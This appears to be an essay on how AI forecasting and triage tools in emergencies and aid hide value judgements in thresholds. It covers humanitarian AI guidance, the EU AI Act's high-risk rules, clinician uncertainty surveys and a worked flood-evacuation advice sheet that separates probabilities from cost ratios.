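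The rules that AI companies publish for their models are more general. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec called for context and a range of perspectives on moral questions, usually without taking a side. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 calls for its model Claude to give balanced information on contested questions. Such rules suit a conversation about a political controversy, but a person with chest pain who asks whether to go to hospital needs an answer. However neutral the wording, "yes" or "no" implies a judgment about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to make an unnecessary trip, so a model could follow these rules perfectly and still apply priorities that its user never chose.

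### What humanitarian guidance asks for

Supporters of wider AI use in aid make a political argument as well as a practical one. Governments have pressed hunger analysts to avoid the word "famine", and a published model that produces the same result from the same data should be harder to influence. Critics reply that automation moves political decisions into the choice of data, algorithm and threshold, where fewer people can see them. Van Wynsberghe and Comes warned in 2020 that drones could also distance aid workers from the people they help and erode the workers' skills. Government pressure is a good reason to publish the rules for declaring a crisis, but a human committee can publish its rules too.

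SAFE AI, a framework by McElhinney and colleagues, takes a middle position. CDAC Network, the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory developed it with British government funding. In a foreword, two British government officials write that AI can improve how agencies understand needs and target resources. McElhinney and colleagues fear that an overstretched sector will turn to unsafe AI to cut costs. The framework is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

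The framework sorts uses of AI into three tiers. Tier 1 covers internal tools whose output is easy to reverse, such as one that summarises notes. Tier 2 covers tools that influence which people or places come first, while a person still decides. Tier 3 covers systems that directly affect people's access to aid, protection or information, and the people affected must help design them. Under the framework, people have a right to know when automation shapes a decision about them, to understand how, and to contest the result. A documented decision not to use AI also counts as a legitimate outcome.

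It is less precise about mistakes. Agencies must rate the "cost of error" from low to high, and unless it's low, a human expert must evaluate the output before anyone acts on it. A single scale can't distinguish a missed flood from a needless evacuation, so both officials would rate the district's forecast "high" and be no closer to agreeing.

The form that agencies fill in has the same gap. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) provides a "Transparency Card" that records what a system does and who answers for it. The full version has a field for decision thresholds, but it's in the section on data and models, which the technical lead completes. A senior manager signs off that section without having to say how many false alarms would be acceptable to avoid one missed event. Two extra lines would fix this, one for that ratio and one for who set it and whom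 they consulted. The programme lead, who already handles the card's questions about community involvement, would be better placed than the technical lead to fill them in.

### What European law covers

The EU AI Act is binding but covers fewer systems. It classes AI systems as *high-risk* if they are meant to classify emergency calls, dispatch or prioritise emergency responders, or triage emergency patients. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains that the Act doesn't ban these systems, but that emergency services will need to review some of their practices.

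The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to a life-threatening emergency as high-risk, even though a person makes the decision. Software that only transcribes the call is not high-risk. A forecasting system is high-risk only if its developer specifically intends it to decide when or where to send responders. A system that predicts how a wildfire will spread is therefore not high-risk unless it also recommends where to put the crews.

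These rules would probably cover a program that recommended where the river district should send evacuation crews, but not one that only gave it a probability, such as 20%. That distinction is sensible, because a recommendation always contains a value judgement and a forecast can avoid the most important one. But if a map turns red when a flood is likely enough, its cut-off also contains a value judgement. The developer could describe the map as a forecast, and officials who sent boats to the red areas would then be relying on the cost ratio behind the cut-off, which no high-risk rule had covered.

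These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, which can include triage software that counts as a medical device. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although the Act as passed in 2024 gave those intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

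High-risk systems will then need human oversight and a declared level of accuracy, among other things. But systems with the same accuracy can reflect different priorities. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calls are real emergencies. If one system misses 40 of them and raises no false alarms, while another misses none and raises 40 false alarms, both are 96% accurate. The Act doesn't require the developer to state how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed emergency, so a call centre that wants to tell the two systems apart will have to ask for separate figures for missed emergencies and false alarms.

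### How do people use separated uncertainty?

LaRocco and colleagues' survey also tested whether clinicians want a different display for different kinds of uncertainty. It described two cases that a prescribing AI had passed to a clinician. In one, the evidence supported several treatments without clearly favouring one. In the other, the AI had data on too few similar patients.

| Preferred display | Several reasonable treatments | Too few similar patients |
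|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The shift makes sense. A summary of the options is useful when the evidence is balanced, but if the AI has little experience of such patients, its ranking may be worthless and could still sway a busy doctor. Even so, more than a third wanted to see the options in the second case. The 136 respondents came mostly from one university hospital system, and they stated their preferences without using the displays. Both cases involve factual uncertainty, so the survey doesn't show whether clinicians would want to see a cost ratio.

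If a system withholds its recommendation, a doctor who sees only the data still has to choose a treatment, but a district facing a flood will probably stay where it is, which is the same as deciding to wait. A forecasting system with too little data on such storms should therefore give a wide range and list what would narrow it, so that officials don't take a lack of advice to mean the district is safe.

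*Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), an older experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc, measured decisions instead of preferences. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and chose each night whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if ice formed. Those who saw the uncertainty in the temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a single temperature. Advice alone didn't improve decisions, but advice combined with the uncertainty estimate produced the best results.

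This is a good reason to keep a recommendation and put the probability beside it. However, the players were students, not emergency managers, and the rules of the game fixed the cost of salt and the size of the penalty. The experiment therefore shows that people can combine a probability with costs they are given. Deciding how much weight to give each outcome under pressure, with lives at stake, is harder.

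### An advice sheet for the river district

The sheet below uses invented details. It's 4:00 pm on Tuesday, and the forecast is the familiar 20%.

| | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Flood watch, no evacuation order. Forecast from 3:00 pm, gauges read at 3:40 pm, next forecast at 9:00 pm | Weather service |
| Probability | 20% chance of a severe flood by noon on Thursday, 80% chance of none. "Severe" means water inside homes | Forecasters |
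| Range | 12% to 28% under other reasonable versions of the model | Forecasters |
| Confidence in the probability | Medium. Floods followed two of ten earlier forecasts at 20%, but the upstream gauge has sent nothing since noon | Forecasters |
| What would change it | An engineer will read the upstream gauge by 6:00 pm. A high reading (40% likely) would raise the chance to 38%, and a low one would cut it to 8% | Forecasters |
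| Time limit | Evacuation takes six hours and must start by 8:00 pm | Safety officer |
| Where the choice flips | Evacuate if a missed flood is more than 4 times as bad as a needless evacuation. Across the range, this figure runs from 2.6 to 7.3 | Calculated from the probability |
| Cost ratio | None agreed. The safety officer uses 10 and the treasurer uses 2 | Named officials |
| Undecided | Which ratio applies. The mayor will choose if the officials still disagree at 6:00 pm. Nobody has consulted the lower town | Mayor |

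A second table sets out who would bear the consequences.

| Group | Evacuation, then no flood | No evacuation, then a severe flood |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 residents of the lower town | A night away from home | Many trapped, mostly after dark |
| 900 day labourers among them | Two days' pay lost as well | Trapped like their neighbours, and their tools lost |
| 250 residents who can't leave without help | A hard journey by bus | The least chance of escape |
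| 40 hospital patients | A transfer that is risky for the five on ventilators | No power once the basement floods |
| District budget | £1 million | Rescue and repair costs, not yet estimated |

The line about the gauge is the most useful. The officials disagree at 4:00 pm, but both would evacuate at 38% and both would wait at 8%, so either reading will settle their dispute, and it is due two hours before the deadline. They can call in the bus drivers, send the engineer and meet again at 6:00 pm. The safety officer may still want to evacuate at once in case the engineer is late or the river rises early, and could ask the forecasters how likely either is.

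Neither official's choice changes across the range from 12% to 28%. But a mayor who settled on a ratio of five would evacuate at 20% and not at 12%, so they would need to know why one version of the model gave the lower figure. Kutej and Rass (2026) point out in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* that many risk assessments reduce uncertainty to a single probability, which shows neither the possible range nor the assumptions behind it. The sheet therefore puts the range and the confidence on their own lines.

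Setting out the groups separately can also reveal a better option. The treasurer may think a missed flood is twice as bad as needlessly evacuating the whole town, but that leaving patients in a flooded hospital is ten times as bad as moving them unnecessarily. The probability of a flood is the same, so the choice about the hospital also changes at a ratio of four. The treasurer could consistently move the hospital at 4:00 pm and wait for the gauge reading before deciding about the rest of the town.

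Software that gave only a recommendation would have displayed "Evacuate the river district". The treasurer would have learned only that the recommendation contradicted their own view, and neither official would have learned about the gauge. Given the same evidence but a default ratio of three instead of five, the same software would have recommended waiting.

A language model could draft most of the sheet, but the district should still ask for the probability separately from the costs and calculate the flip point (80 divided by 20) outside the model.

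### Is this too slow?

Most of the sheet doesn't change from storm to storm, so the district can work out the consequences for each group, the time an evacuation takes and the cost ratio in the dry season. Forecasters then only have to update a few lines when a flood is coming and there is no time to write two tables. If the council has agreed on a ratio of six, the first line can be "20%, above our threshold of 14%: evacuate", with everything else underneath for anyone who has time to read it.

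Some warnings leave only seconds to respond, as when a sensor detects an earthquake and a train has to brake. A machine must then act at a preset threshold, and people have to debate the sheet beforehand. Similarly, McElhinney and colleagues recommend their framework for crises where operations are already running and for planning ahead for sudden ones.

Speed also has a drawback, since people in the experiment that Domfeh and Dancy describe caught fewer of an AI's mistakes when they had less time. For the highest tier of risk, McElhinney and colleagues recommend slowing staff down by requiring them to review the AI's output before they can use it. The river district has four hours, so it has time for this review, which would be a poor idea ten minutes before a deadline.

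### Does it shift the blame to the user?

A developer could use the sheet to avoid blame. If the software shows only "20%, you decide", the official gets the blame for every bad outcome, including those that a poor forecast caused. Clinicians already worry about this, and one told LaRocco and colleagues that if clinicians were held responsible at all, "then I would never want to use AI".

Survey respondents rated, from 0 to 5, how responsible each of five parties was after a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had prescribed. In all four versions of the story, they gave more responsibility on average to the organisations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) than to the clinician and the patient. The gap was narrowest when the AI had reported low confidence and passed the case to a clinician, who then agreed with the AI. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that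 clinicians accept more responsibility when they can make a real judgement under uncertainty that the AI has acknowledged. They didn't test whether this holds when the clinician has too little time to study the case.

This is why the sheet names a supplier for each line. If floods follow half of the 20% forecasts, the forecasters have to explain why. If the forecasts are sound but the town evacuates more often than most people want, whoever set the ratio has to answer for it. The official on duty is responsible for reading the sheet and for any departure from the agreed rule. Staff can record a brief reason when they accept or override the advice, as SAFE AI suggests for its highest tier. A later inquiry could then judge the decision by what people knew at 4:00 pm. If the evacuation proved needless, the inquiry would see that this was always the most likely result, given a 20% chance of flooding.

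The protection fails if the official has no real choice. An official with no buses, no authority to order an evacuation and only two minutes to read the sheet doesn't control the decision, even if they sign the sheet.

### Are some values beyond trading?

Humanitarian agencies commit themselves to *impartiality*, which means giving aid according to need alone, with the most urgent cases first. Many aid workers see a cost ratio as a way of bargaining over that duty, and they have a point about some choices. An agency shouldn't calculate how much extra efficiency would justify skipping a village because of its religion. Rules against such trade-offs belong outside the calculation, as limits on which options it may include. SAFE AI handles them as "red lines", which agencies and communities agree on before anyone builds the system.

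Impartiality still leaves hard choices within those limits. Suppose an agency has one boat. There is a 90% chance that 100 people are cut off in one village and a 30% chance that 400 are cut off in another. The expected number of people cut off is 90 in the first village and 120 in the second. The principle rules out choosing between them by religion or politics, but it doesn't settle whether to go where the expected number is higher or where people are more likely to be cut off. Two aid workers equally committed to helping according to need could disagree about where to send the boat.

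Treating a loss as infinitely bad also leads to a policy few people accept. If no number of needless evacuations could outweigh one missed flood, the cost ratio is infinite and the action threshold is zero. The river district would then have evacuated on all 100 of its past forecasts, since even the lowest was 2%, and 90 of those evacuations would have been needless. Anyone who thinks that is too many accepts some threshold above zero.

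People may still find it offensive to write down that a missed flood is "ten times as bad" as a lost day's work, and an agency that insists on the number may lose their cooperation. The council could instead show residents how many floods each policy would have caught over the past 100 forecasts and how often they would have left home unnecessarily, then ask which policy they prefer. Their answer would narrow the cost ratio to a range without anyone having to say what a life is worth.
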